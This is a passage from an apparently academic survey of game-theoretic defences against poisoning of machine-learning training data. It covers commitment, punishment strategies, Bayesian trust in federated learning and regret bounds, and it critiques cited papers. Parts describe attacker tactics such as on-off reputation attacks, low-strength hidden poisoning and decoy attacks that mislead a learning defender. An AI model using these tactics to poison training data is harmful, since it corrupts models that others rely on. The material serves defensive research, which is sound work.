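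*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves a general version of this result. Its examples include arms control, where an inspector decides whether to inspect and a country decides whether to cheat. If the inspector can commit, it inspects with the same probability as in the equilibrium without commitment, but the country now complies. The inspector gains and the country does no worse. The result holds only if the inspector prefers compliance to cheating at this inspection rate. The learner in the vehicle game meets that condition, since at a defence rate of two-thirds it loses 0.2 without an attack and 0.6 with one.

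Commitment has no such value in Ou and Samavi's game, which is zero-sum. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the best commitment in a zero-sum game does exactly as well as the equilibrium. Ou and Samavi's learner could therefore publish its filters and their probabilities without losing or gaining anything. The vehicle game isn't zero-sum, because the attacker's costs are not a gain for the learner, and those costs make deterrence possible.

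### When commitment fails

Conitzer requires that the leader be unable to go back on the commitment and that the other player see it before moving. An announcement alone is not enough, because once the attacker stays away, the learner could save 0.3 in a round by leaving the defence off, and an attacker who expects this will attack. Von Stengel suggests that the inspector use a "roulette wheel" or some other random device whose probabilities the other side can verify. A learner might similarly let an outside auditor make the draw.

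For randomising to help, the attacker must know the probability of defence but not the result of each draw. If it knows when the defence is off, it attacks only then, and a learner that defends two-thirds of the time loses about 0.47 per round. Always defending would deter every attack and lose only 0.3 per round. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for network monitoring that randomising can't beat the best fixed choice if attackers can see the draw. A learner that filters its data after collecting them can keep the draw secret by waiting to draw until the poison has arrived.

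The learner also needs to know the attacker's costs. If attacking costs 0.3 instead of 0.4, deterrence requires defending in more than five rounds out of six. A learner that has committed to defending 68% of the time would then face an attack every round and lose about 0.60 per round, more than if it had never committed. If attacking costs less than 0.2, no amount of defending will deter the attacker.

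Even with the right payoffs, committing to defend exactly two-thirds of the time may not work. At that rate the attacker is indifferent between attacking and not attacking, and the standard theory assumes that an indifferent attacker does what is best for the learner. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, instead consider attackers who make small mistakes and choose equally often between options of equal value. Such an attacker would attack in half the rounds, and the learner's loss would return to 0.4. Defending very slightly more often would hardly help, because an error-prone attacker barely responds to tiny differences in payoff.

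Rahman and colleagues tested the standard plan in simulated computer networks with decoy machines. In one network, the defender's expected score under the plan was −63.1, but the actual score was about −80 because the attackers spread their attacks over equally attractive targets instead of choosing the one that suited the defender.

In practice, an attacker may have to infer the probability from the learner's past behaviour. Conitzer, in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), notes that a defender can build a reputation for playing a particular mixed strategy. Economists have long disagreed about how valuable commitment is when others observe it imperfectly. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), early work questioned the value of committing to a fixed action in this case, while later work found that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy keeps the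 advantage.

However, the leader needs a safety margin. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, studied followers who see only a limited number of past rounds and respond to the frequencies they observe. When the leader commits to a probability exactly on the boundary, the observed frequency falls on the wrong side about half the time, even with a longer record. They showed that the leader can get close to the ideal payoff by committing to a probability slightly inside the boundary, and that the necessary margin shrinks as the record grows.

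In the vehicle game, suppose the attacker watches 100 rounds and attacks if it has seen the defence in fewer than two-thirds of them. A learner that defends 68% of the time has about a 37% chance of falling below that threshold, which raises its expected loss to about 0.35. If it defends 75% of the time, the chance drops to about 3%, and its expected loss is about 0.23.

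## Punishing and forgiving an attacker over repeated rounds

A learner that faces the same attacker every week can also deter it by filtering leniently while the attacker shows restraint and threatening to filter harshly if the restraint ends. The attacker has to weigh what it could gain this week against what it would lose later. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2024) built a defence on this idea in *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*.

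### Soft and hard moves

In this game, the learner collects a batch of data each round and trims everything beyond a chosen percentile. Each player picks a position between two points. At the inner point, poison does as much harm as trimming it away would, so the learner has no reason to trim further in. The outer point is the most extreme value the learner expects the attacker to try. The attacker plays soft by placing poison near the inner point and hard by placing it near the outer one. For the learner, trimming near the outer point is soft, and trimming near the inner point is hard because it also discards a lot of honest data.

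A threat, like a commitment, works only if the attacker knows about it. After each round, the learner posts its retained data on a public board that the attacker can read. The attacker also knows where the learner trimmed in the previous round, and both players accept the same measure of data quality.

Suppose soft poison does 2 units of harm and hard poison does 10. Soft trimming does the learner 1 unit of harm by discarding honest data, while hard trimming does 6 but removes all the poison.

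| | Soft poison | Hard poison |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft trimming** | learner −3, attacker 2 | learner −11, attacker 10 |
| **Hard trimming** | learner −6, attacker 0 | learner −6, attacker 0 |

In a single round, the attacker never does worse by playing hard, so the learner trims hard. The learner gets −6 and the attacker gets 0, although both would have done better if both had played soft.

Fu and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. Their printed table has two sign errors, so it shows hard poison helping a lenient learner and hurting the attacker. With those signs, both players would choose soft moves in a single round, and there would be no dilemma. The table above uses the signs that follow from the paper's definitions.

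Even with those signs, the game isn't strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because only the attacker is tempted to break a truce. The learner prefers soft trimming whenever the poison is soft, like a player in a stag hunt, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes as a game where each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. The threat therefore only has to deter the attacker.

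### When the threat works

Suppose the learner trims softly until it sees hard poison, then trims hard for ever. An attacker who complies gains 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total at a discount factor of δ. One who cheats gains 10 immediately and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good if

2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 10,

so the attacker complies if δ is at least 0.8. The learner then loses 3 per round instead of 6.

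The learner also has a reason to carry out this threat. Once the attacker expects hard trimming forever, it gains nothing by holding back, so it poisons hard, and the learner's best response is to trim hard. In the vehicle game, by contrast, a learner that had announced a defence rate could save money by quietly defending less.

Some attackers don't care enough about the future for any threat to deter them. For example, a contractor who poisons a spam filter to block a rival's bid has no use for the filter after the deadline.

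### The last round

The truce fails if both players know when the game will end. Suppose they know that the operator will retire a filter after 52 weekly updates. In week 52 the attacker has no later punishment to fear, so it poisons heavily, and the learner, expecting this, trims heavily. Since nothing that happens in week 51 can change week 52, the attacker has no reason to hold back in week 51 either. The same reasoning applies to week 50 and so on, back to the first week. Fu and colleagues therefore require that data collection continue indefinitely.

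The truce can also hold when the number of rounds is uncertain. If there is always some chance of another round, the attacker can treat that chance as a discount factor. With the payoffs above, an otherwise perfectly patient attacker complies if the chance is at least 80%, which means it expects five or more rounds, counting the current one.

However, the uncertainty has to last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players may be able to work out a date after which the chance of continuing stays too low to deter cheating. They will then expect cheating from that date, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning ends the truce in each earlier round.

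### A tit-for-tat that never forgives

Fu and colleagues call their permanent punishment "tit-for-tat", but game theorists usually give that name to a more forgiving rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. This more forgiving rule won two well-known computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, although later tournaments have made researchers more sceptical of it.

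The forgiving version would fail in the trimming game. The attacker could alternate between cheating and accepting one round of hard trimming, which would earn it an average of 5 per round instead of the 2 it gets by complying. It gains an extra 8 by cheating and loses only 2 in each round of punishment. At δ = 0.9, the learner has to trim hard for at least six rounds to make cheating unprofitable.

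A permanent punishment deters more strongly, but triggering it by mistake does more harm. The learner adds a margin to the quality test that triggers the punishment, to allow for normal variation in the data. (The inequality in the printed algorithm points the wrong way.) The margin makes false alarms rarer, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that one will happen if the game goes on long enough.

Suppose the learner wrongly detects cheating in 2% of the rounds in which the attacker complies. If the punishment is permanent, the truce lasts 50 rounds on average, and the learner then loses 6 per round forever. If the learner instead trims hard for seven rounds and then forgives, its long-run average loss is about 3.4. Six rounds would be too few to deter cheating, because false alarms make the truce less valuable to the attacker.

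### Missed cheating

The learner may also fail to notice that the attacker has cheated. Fu and colleagues study this problem under local differential privacy, where contributors add random noise to their data to protect their privacy. The noise makes poisoned data harder to recognise.

Let g be the gain from a round of cheating, c the part of it that the attacker gives up by complying, and p the chance that the learner misses the cheating. (The paper writes d for the discount factor and δ for c.) The condition for compliance follows in three steps:

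1. An attacker who always complies gains g − c per round, for a total of (g − c)/(1 − δ).
2. An attacker who cheats gains g now. With probability p it escapes notice and can cheat again in the next round, and otherwise it gains nothing more. Its total is therefore g/(1 − δp).
3. Complying is better if the first total exceeds the second, which simplifies to

c < g × (δ − δp) / (1 − δp).

At δ = 0.9, the factor on the right is 0.82 if the learner misses half of all cheating and 0.47 if it misses 90%. In the example, the attacker gives up 8 out of 10, or 0.8, by complying, so it complies in the first case and cheats in the second. The learner has to catch at least 44% of cheating for the threat to work. If it catches all cheating, the condition becomes c < δg, which in the example is the earlier requirement that δ exceed 0.8.

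The calculation above uses only the attacker's gain from cooperation for g, because an attacker has no reason to count the learner's. Fu and colleagues instead average the two players' gains, assuming the players are symmetrical. They also suggest that near-certain detection calls for a substantial change in c. Their formula allows a larger change, because better detection makes compliance easier to secure, but doesn't require one.

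### The elastic rule

The second rule, called elastic, replaces permanent punishment with a temporary penalty that grows with the offence. The learner scores each batch from 0 to 1 and sets its next filter at

(1 − kq) × soft position + kq × hard position,

where q is the score and k is the strength of the response. For the rule to punish poisoning, the score has to rise with the amount or severity of the poison. At k = 0.5, even the worst batch moves the filter only halfway to the hard position, and a clean batch brings it back.

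The experiments used a different formula, in percentiles. If B is a baseline and A is the position of the last round's poison, the learner's next filter is at

B + k(A − B − 1).

The attacker also follows a fixed rule, placing its next poison at B − 3 + k(T − B), where T is the position of the last filter. With B = 90 and k = 0.5, the filter starts at the 87th percentile and the poison at the 91st, so the learner discards the first batch of poison. All later poison gets through, and the filter soon settles at about 87.3 and the poison at about 85.7. The learner's rule therefore makes the poison less extreme but doesn't keep it out.

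The formula also rewards the attacker for extreme poison instead of punishing it. If the attacker departs from its expected strategy and puts poison at the 99th percentile, the learner discards that poison but then loosens its filter to the 94th percentile. The attacker can then get poison through at the 93rd percentile in the next round.

Fu and colleagues justify the elastic rule with an analogy from physics. They treat rounds as time and each player's accumulated payoff as a position, then take as an axiom that these positions obey the principle of least action, from which physicists derive the motion of pendulums and springs. Two players with opposing aims have no obvious reason to obey it. The theory implies that once play settles down, each accumulated payoff grows at a constant rate, but that is true whenever both players repeat the same moves.

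In theory, the payoffs under the elastic rule oscillate forever, like two weights joined by a spring, but the scripted positions settle within a few rounds. The derivation also has a sign error, and as printed it implies that the gap between the payoffs would grow exponentially. Neither problem affects the conditions for deterrence, which depend only on the payoffs and the discount factor.

### What the experiments measured

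The main experiments used k-means clustering, which sorts data into groups around central points. Fu and colleagues ran 20 rounds on each of three datasets of 600 to 20,000 examples and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. They compared their rules against fixed filters and against no defence.

| Attack ratio | Result with the baseline at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|
| up to 1% | no defence did best, because trimming mostly discarded honest data |
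| 5–15% | no defence became worse, and the benefit of trimming roughly matched its cost |
| 20–50% | tit-for-tat and elastic did clearly better than fixed filters |

The elastic rule with k = 0.5 generally did best. With the baseline at the 97th percentile, trimming did less harm at low attack ratios but helped less at high ones.

They also trained a support vector machine on the smallest dataset, with an attack ratio of 40%.

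| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean data, no attack | 96.8% |
| Tit-for-tat | 96.1% |
| Elastic, k = 0.5 | 95.7% |
| Elastic, k = 0.1 | 95.6% |
| No defence | 95.5% |
| Fixed filter, poison spread at random above the 90th percentile | 95.1% |
| Fixed filter, poison just inside its edge | 94.9% |

The weaker elastic rule did 0.1 percentage points better than using no defence, which is less than one example in a dataset of 600. Tit-for-tat's lead of 0.6 points is more convincing but still small.

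A more serious problem is that each defence faced a different attacker. Without a defence, the attacker put its poison at the 99th percentile. Against one of the fixed filters, it put the poison just inside the filter's cutoff, and against the elastic rule it followed a script that moved the poison inwards. The results therefore show how well the learner does if the attacker responds to the threat by holding back, but they don't test whether the attacker would do so. The k-means experiments also assumed that tit-for-tat never triggered its punishment early. By the paper's own argument, an attacker who knew there were only 20 rounds would have had no reason to comply in any of them.

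In another test, the attacker varied how much poison it placed at the 90th and 99th percentiles. With all of it at the 90th, poison made up 22.7% of the data left after trimming under either rule. With all of it at the 99th, the share was 18.2% for tit-for-tat and 14.4% for elastic. Fu and colleagues conclude that attackers who follow the equilibrium do better. But these percentages don't measure harm, and a point at the 99th percentile can do more damage than one at the 90th. The paper also describes the attacker at the 99th percentile as following the equilibrium, although by its own definitions that is the hard move.

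The last experiment used about a million New York taxi pick-up times with noise added for privacy. At attack ratios from 5% to 45%, the trimming rules estimated the data more accurately than an earlier method designed for noisy data. With heavy noise, the learner mistook more honest values for poison, and trimming did more harm.

### The price of deterrence

An attacker who gains nothing by complying loses nothing when the learner punishes it. To have something to take away, the learner must tolerate some poison. By the condition above, the attacker has to gain at least

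g(1 − δ) / (1 − δp)

per round from complying. If cheating gains it 10, the smallest sufficient amounts are as follows.

| Chance that the learner misses cheating | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 0.9 |

The learner loses little by deterring a patient attacker, because such an attacker cares about a long series of small gains. Deterring an impatient attacker can cause larger losses than it prevents. In the worst case in the table, the learner would lose 5.3 to poison and 1 to soft trimming, a total of 6.3, compared with 6 if it trimmed hard in every round.

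These figures assume that the attacker gains nothing under hard trimming, but it can move its poison just inside the new cutoff, as it does in Ou and Samavi's game. If it still gains 1 per round, the learner can hold it to a gain of 2 only if δ is at least 0.89. If it still gains 2, no threat can deter it from seeking more. This is a real risk under Fu and colleagues' definitions, because soft poison already lies close to the hard filter's cutoff.

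Threats work more naturally against players who want the learner to succeed. *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2021) studies organisations that repeatedly train a shared model, some of which are tempted to free-ride by letting the others do the work. It relies on the folk theorem from game theory, by which almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. A free rider still wants a good model, so it suffers if the others stop cooperating. The same threat may not deter a poisoner who wants the model to fail.

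The learner can also pay participants to comply. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025), a server tests each participant's update on 200 clean examples and pays 10 if it passes. Producing an update costs the participant 2, so an honest participant earns about 8 per round, while a poisoner whose update fails loses 2. Because the server pays in the same round, a known end date doesn't weaken the incentive.

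In a test on handwritten digits, half of the 100 participants trained on false labels. The shared model was 96.7% accurate, compared with 43.5% when the server averaged all the updates. The malicious participants kept poisoning in every round, so the test shows that the check worked but doesn't show that payment changed anyone's behaviour. Commey and colleagues also assume that attackers care only about payment. If poisoned updates passed the check half the time, an attacker who valued a successful attack at more than 10 would still do better by poisoning.

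### Controlling the attacker's long-run payoff

A learner can build forgiveness into its threat more precisely with a zero-determinant strategy, which William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced in 2012 for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using such a strategy chooses each move with probabilities that depend on the previous round. It sets these probabilities so that the two players' long-run average payoffs satisfy a fixed linear relationship, whatever the other player does.

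The method works in the trimming example. Suppose the learner follows these rules:

- After soft trimming and soft poison, it trims softly again.
- After soft trimming and hard poison, it trims hard.
- After hard trimming, it returns to soft trimming with probability 1/8 and otherwise trims hard again.

The average payoffs then satisfy

attacker's average = 2 + (learner's average + 3) / 4.

If the attacker always plays soft, it gains 2 per round and the learner loses 3. If it always plays hard, the learner trims softly in only one round out of nine, so the attacker gains about 1.1 and the learner loses about 6.6. Mixing the two gives payoffs on the straight line between these outcomes. The attacker can still hurt the learner more, but only by reducing its own gain, so its best choice is to comply. Punishment lasts eight rounds on average, and a discount factor of 0.9 is just high enough for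 the attacker to comply.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, developed such strategies for moving-target defence, a different security problem in which the defender keeps shifting its protection among several targets while the attacker chooses which one to attack. Depending on the relationship it enforces, the defender can fix the attacker's average payoff, claim the larger share of any improvement, or leave the larger share to the attacker, but the payoffs determine which relationships are possible.

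A zero-determinant strategy never does better than the defender's best commitment in a Stackelberg game against an attacker who responds optimally, though it sometimes does equally well. It is faster to compute, since the number of steps grows roughly as K³ for K targets, while finding the best commitment can take exponentially many. Cheng and colleagues found only a small loss in performance in simulated networks of connected devices.

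They also simulated a client who checks the work of crowdsourced workers. The workers alternated between honest and malicious behaviour instead of choosing the best response to the client's strategy. If the worker started out malicious, the zero-determinant strategy gave the client a higher average payoff than the Stackelberg commitment. If the worker started out honest, the client's average payoff fluctuated less.

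A learner using such a strategy against poisoning would have to know what the attacker did in the previous round, which is difficult if the attacker hides its poison among honest data. The strategy also assumes that every round is the same game, but poison from earlier rounds can still affect a retrained model. Markov games would account for this carryover, but Cheng and colleagues leave them to future work.

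## Hidden attackers, beliefs and deception

A threat such as Fu and colleagues' tit-for-tat works only if the learner can tell whether the attacker cheated. In federated learning, the server often can't tell, because it never sees the clients' data (clients are the participating devices or organisations). An odd update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data, so the server has to judge how likely each explanation is.

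### Updating a belief about a client

Commey and colleagues give each client a private type, benevolent or malicious, and give the server a prior probability that any client is malicious. A server that sees several updates from the same client can revise this probability with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of such an update from a malicious client / chance from an honest one).

Suppose 10% of clients are malicious, and updates look unusual 60% of the time from a malicious client and 20% of the time from an honest one. Each unusual update then triples the odds that the client sending it is malicious.

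| Odd updates in a row | Odds that the client is malicious | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |

An ordinary-looking update halves the odds that a client is malicious, because 40% of malicious updates and 80% of honest ones look ordinary. An odd update triples them, so one odd update followed by two ordinary ones multiplies the odds by 3 × ½ × ½, or ¾. A client could therefore attack in every third round while the server's estimate of those odds kept falling. The calculation fails because it assumes that malicious clients look odd 60% of the time, and this one chooses to do so less often.

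*Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes an "on-off" strategy in which the attacker behaves well to build a reputation, attacks, and then behaves well again until its reputation recovers.

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) builds a defence on beliefs of this kind. The server scores each update by its direction, its size and its effect on accuracy, and revises its belief about the client accordingly. A reinforcement-learning program then raises, lowers or holds the server's trust in the client. Palit tested the defence on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with a fifth of the clients malicious. The final model was 61% accurate, and the attackers' backdoor worked 41% of the time.

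The defence was hardly better than chance at telling the clients apart. It ranked a malicious client as more suspicious than an honest one about 53% of the time. A controller that adjusted trust at random scored 51%, yet its model was only 16% accurate. Palit attributes the defence's higher model accuracy to the program's use of evidence over many rounds, but better detection can't explain much of the gap. Part of it may arise because Palit's formula doesn't rescale the trust scores to add up to one, so lowering them at random shrinks the whole model.

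### An attacker that wants to stay hidden

In *StratFL*, the attacker has a reason not to attack at full strength. Each round, it picks a number a between 0 and 1 and multiplies the honest gradients of the clients it controls by 1 − 2a. A gradient determines the direction in which a client adjusts the model. A client is honest at a = 0, contributes nothing new at a = 0.5, and pushes the model in the opposite direction at a = 1. The server gives each client a weight s between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average of their models. Neither the attacker nor the server sees the other's choice.

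The server tries to minimise the shared model's expected loss, a measure of its errors, on a private set of validation data. The attacker tries to maximise

(expected loss of the shared model) − λ × (total weight its clients have lost),

where a client with weight s has lost 1 − s. Suppose an attacker with three clients could raise the loss by 0.5, but the server would respond by cutting each client's weight from 1 to 0.8. The clients would lose 0.6 in total. At λ = 0.5 the attack is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and at λ = 1 it is worth −0.1, so the attacker waits. Both players optimise only the current round, so λ has to represent everything the attacker could do later with its clients' good standing.

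A round of the algorithm goes like this:

1. The clients train on their own data and send in their models, after the attacker has altered the gradients of the ones it controls.
2. The server measures each model's loss on its validation data. It expects an honest client to improve on the previous shared model by at least a small margin, 1% in the experiments.
3. It turns any shortfall into a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The client's average score over the last five rounds becomes the server's estimate of the probability that the client is compromised.
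4. Using these probabilities, the server adjusts the weights by a small step that reduces its expected loss, and combines the models.
5. The attacker compares its clients' models with the new shared model on validation data of its own. From this it estimates how much weight its clients received, and it adjusts a by a small step that improves its objective.

The printed formula for the suspicion score has the wrong sign, so it would make the most helpful clients look the most suspicious. The steps above follow the paper's explanation instead.

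The five-round average is simpler than Bayes' rule but drops old evidence sooner. An attack stops affecting the server's estimate after five quiet rounds, although the client may not yet have regained all its weight.

### How well the defence worked

The researchers tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. They used ten clients and 50 rounds, and let the attacker control between one and nine of the clients. They compared it with plain averaging and five other defences:

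- Krum, which in its basic form keeps the update closest to its neighbours.
- The trimmed mean and the median, which the server applies to each model parameter separately.
- FLTrust, which compares updates with one that the server computes from its own clean data.
- FLANDERS, which looks for unusual changes in clients' updates over time.

On MNIST, every method stayed at around 99% accuracy with up to four malicious clients. With five, the trimmed mean and the median fell to 10%, no better than guessing. The new algorithm stayed above 99% with seven malicious clients, began to decline with eight and fell to 10% with nine. On CIFAR-10, every method lost accuracy as the number of malicious clients rose, but the new algorithm lost the least when there were five or fewer. The researchers put its overall advantage at 10%.

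On the easier dataset, the algorithm helped only when the attacker controlled at least half the clients. The researchers are inconsistent about what happened when the attacker controlled the highest shares of clients, reporting that FLTrust did best there but also that the new algorithm led at every share on CIFAR-10. They dismiss FLTrust's need for clean training data on the server as unrealistic, yet their own server needs 1,000 clean, labelled images for validation.

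Within ten rounds, the server's weights closely matched the clients' true types. The remaining error was largest when only one client was malicious, which is the case most like a hidden attacker. The mean squared error across the ten clients was then about 0.01. If that error came entirely from the malicious client, as the researchers suggest, the server was still giving that client about a third of full weight.

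The researchers also kept λ at 1 throughout. A more cautious attacker would do less damage per round but might be harder to detect, and the experiments don't show which effect matters more.

### Teaching the defender the wrong lesson

Instead of hiding, an attacker can let the defender see attacks that mislead the defender about its goals. If the defender trains a model on past attacks to predict future ones, the attacker can poison that model too, because the attacker supplies its training data.

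Most of the research on this problem concerns security games, in which a defender divides guards among several targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. These games model patrols, such as those by rangers protecting wildlife from poachers, and their results apply to data poisoning only by analogy.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example with one guard and two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 whichever target was attacked, while the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B.

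If the defender knows this, it guards A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. Attacking either target then gains the attacker 0.75 on average. By the usual convention, the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks A, so the defender loses 0.25 on average. Suppose instead that the defender has to learn the payoffs from the attacker's behaviour, and the attacker acts as if A were also worth only 1. The defender then guards both targets equally, and the attacker attacks A, gaining 1.5 on average while the defender loses 0.5.

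A defender who knew nothing about the attacker and prepared for the worst would also have guarded both targets equally. Gan and colleagues proved that in these games the attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to its worst-case strategy, so the defender gains nothing by learning. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020), Birmpas, Gan and colleagues showed that in a wider class of games the follower can always compute false payoffs that are optimal or nearly so.

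### Deception over several rounds

Gan and colleagues ignore what happens while the defender is learning. In a repeated game, the attacker has to pass up good targets in early rounds to deceive the defender. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, studied when this is worthwhile.

In the game, the attacker is one of several types, each with different payoffs. The defender knows the possible types and how likely each is, but not which one it faces. In every round, both players choose at the same time and then see what the other did. The defender updates its belief with Bayes' rule, allowing for the possibility that each type may be imitating another. The equilibrium must hold at every point in the game, given the defender's beliefs.

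Nguyen and colleagues proved that there is always an equilibrium in which both players' choices depend only on the attacker's past moves. This left far fewer histories to consider. They then wrote the conditions for an equilibrium as an optimisation problem whose minimum is zero, and solved it for random games of two or three rounds.

Attackers deceived most when the defender's initial belief was far from certain either way. They also deceived more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had nearly enough guards to cover them all. They were somewhat more likely to deceive in the first round of a three-round game than of a two-round game, because they had longer to benefit. A defender who assumed that the attacker always took the best immediate target suffered what the researchers call a significant loss, which they show in graphs without exact figures. Allowing for deception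 removed most of that loss.

Deception doesn't always benefit the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues also studied games with two targets, two types and one guard, in which the defender commits to its patrol probabilities before each attack, and found an equilibrium where the attacker takes the best target every time. Gan and colleagues' example also has two targets and one guard, but its defender takes the attacker's behaviour at face value.

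*The Art of Manipulation* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2022) studies a defender who faces an attacker over four or eight rounds. In each round, the defender fits a statistical model to all past attacks and then chooses the patrol that would work best if the model were right. The simplest such model, quantal response, assumes that attackers make mistakes but choose better targets more often. The real attacker makes no mistakes but pretends to, spreading up to 50 attacks per round over the targets to mislead the defender.

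To plan these attacks, Nguyen and Sinha calculated how a small change in one round's attacks would alter the model the defender fits, the patrol the defender then chooses, and so on through the later rounds. They repeatedly adjusted the whole plan to raise the attacker's total payoff, starting from several different plans and keeping the best result. The following results are from four-round games with 12 targets, for an attacker who assumed that the defender used quantal response.

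| Model the defender actually used | Attacker's average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Quantal response | 1.03 |
| SUQR, a more complex model | 0.41 |
| SHARP, the most complex of the three | 0.20 |
| No manipulation | 0.03 |

A wrong guess could also leave the attacker worse off than not manipulating at all, as happened when the attacker planned against SHARP but the defender used quantal response. The average gain per round was smaller over eight rounds than over four, since deception requires some sacrifice in every round and has less time to bring a benefit near the end. The defender lost significantly whether or not the attacker guessed its model correctly, though again only graphs show by how much.

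These figures may overstate the effect of deception. In the comparison without manipulation, the defender plays the standard Stackelberg strategy instead of fitting a model. Some of the difference could therefore come from using a model of error-prone attackers against an attacker who makes no errors.

Deception could require less sacrifice in data poisoning than in poaching. A poacher who sets traps in a poor area gives up a day's catch, while a spammer can send a thousand crude decoys and lose almost nothing. If the filter's operator concludes from the decoys that poison always lies at the 99th percentile, the spammer can put the real poison at the 95th.

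### Learning from an attacker who may be lying

One response is to make lying unprofitable. In the example with two targets, suppose the defender responds to the false payoffs by guarding A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker who claims to value both equally must now attack B or reveal that it lied. It gains about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would have gained by being truthful. Gan and colleagues developed this idea into a policy that the defender announces in advance. The policy assigns a patrol to each apparent type of attacker so that every type does best by being honest. If the number of possible types is finite, a computer can find the best such policy efficiently.

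In most of their random games, the defender lost little by ignoring manipulation. It lost much more when the possible attacker types included one whose gains exactly equalled the defender's losses, because other types then imitated that one. In those games the best policy recovered much of the loss, and sometimes nearly all. However, the policy assumes that the attacker keeps up the imitation forever. A spammer who has misled a filter can stop pretending as soon as the filter changes.

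The defender can also allow for deception when it updates its beliefs, as in Nguyen and colleagues' equilibrium. This requires knowing the payoffs of every possible attacker type and takes a lot of computation. Finding the equilibrium took more than 24 minutes with three rounds and only five targets.

Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021), in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, instead work out what the data could have looked like before the manipulation. Suppose 66 of 110 recorded attacks were on target A, and a deceiver made 10 of the 110. Then between 56 and 66 of the 100 genuine attacks were on A, and the defender can choose the patrol with the best worst-case result in that range. Butler and colleagues apply this idea to the quantal response model, where a single number describes how reliably attackers choose good targets. They narrow the range by assuming that the deceiver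 chose the lie that would help it most against an unsuspecting defender.

In their experiments, the defender did significantly better and the deceiver worse, even when the range was wide. But the defender has to know how much of the data the deceiver controls, and a deceiver who expects the correction could choose a different lie.

A defender can avoid the problem by ignoring past attacks and preparing for the worst case, or by training against simulated attackers, as in the Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game. In the two-target example, a defender that prepares for the worst case loses 0.5, compared with 0.25 if it could learn the truth.

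Finally, the defender can wait before acting on what it learns. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) notes that auction researchers often use batching and delays to limit manipulation by bidders who discount the future. Suppose a lie lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 today and raises it by 5 when the defender acts on the lie. If the defender waits 20 rounds, that gain is worth only 0.6 today to an attacker with a discount factor of 0.9, so the attacker is better off not lying. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gain is still worth 4.1, so lying is still worthwhile. Delay therefore works best against impatient attackers, unlike the threat of punishment.

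## Regret guarantees against an attacker who reacts

An attacker can deceive a learner that estimates the attacker's goals from past attacks, and a learner that prepares for the worst case may sacrifice performance for protection it doesn't need. Online learning, the theory of making repeated decisions without assumptions about what comes next, can avoid both problems. The learner assumes nothing about the attacker and aims only to do nearly as well as the best fixed choice would have done. Most of this theory is general or deals with other security problems, but it applies to poisoning if we treat each filter or training rule as a choice and the damage in each round as its loss.

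### External regret and multiplicative weights

Suppose a learner picks one of N filters in each of T rounds, and each filter's loss in a round lies between 0 and 1. The learner's external regret is

(learner's total loss) − (total loss of the best single filter on the same data).

The learner finds out which filter was best only at the end. It can still keep its regret low with an algorithm known as multiplicative weights:

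1. Give every filter a weight of 1.
2. Pick a filter at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, work out what each filter would have lost on that round's data.
4. Multiply each filter's weight by β to the power of its loss, where β is a number between 0 and 1, and return to step 2.

A learner chooses among three filters, with β = 0.5. In the first round, poison gets past the loose filter, which has a loss of 1. The medium filter stops the poison and has no loss. The strict filter also stops it but discards some legitimate mail, so its loss is 0.5. The weights become 0.5, 1 and 0.71, so the learner next picks the loose filter with probability 23%, the medium one with 45% and the strict one with 32%. After a second round with the same losses, the probabilities are 14%, 57% and 29%.

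The algorithm works because every loss the learner suffers shrinks the total weight, yet the total can never fall below the weight of the best filter. The learner can therefore lose a lot only if the best filter has also lost a lot. With β tuned to the length of the game, the expected external regret is at most about

√(T ln N / 2).

With ten filters, the regret bound is 0.11 per round after 100 rounds and 0.011 after 10,000. It holds against any attacker, including one who knows the algorithm and its current weights, as long as the attacker can't predict the random draw.

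### A committee of classifiers

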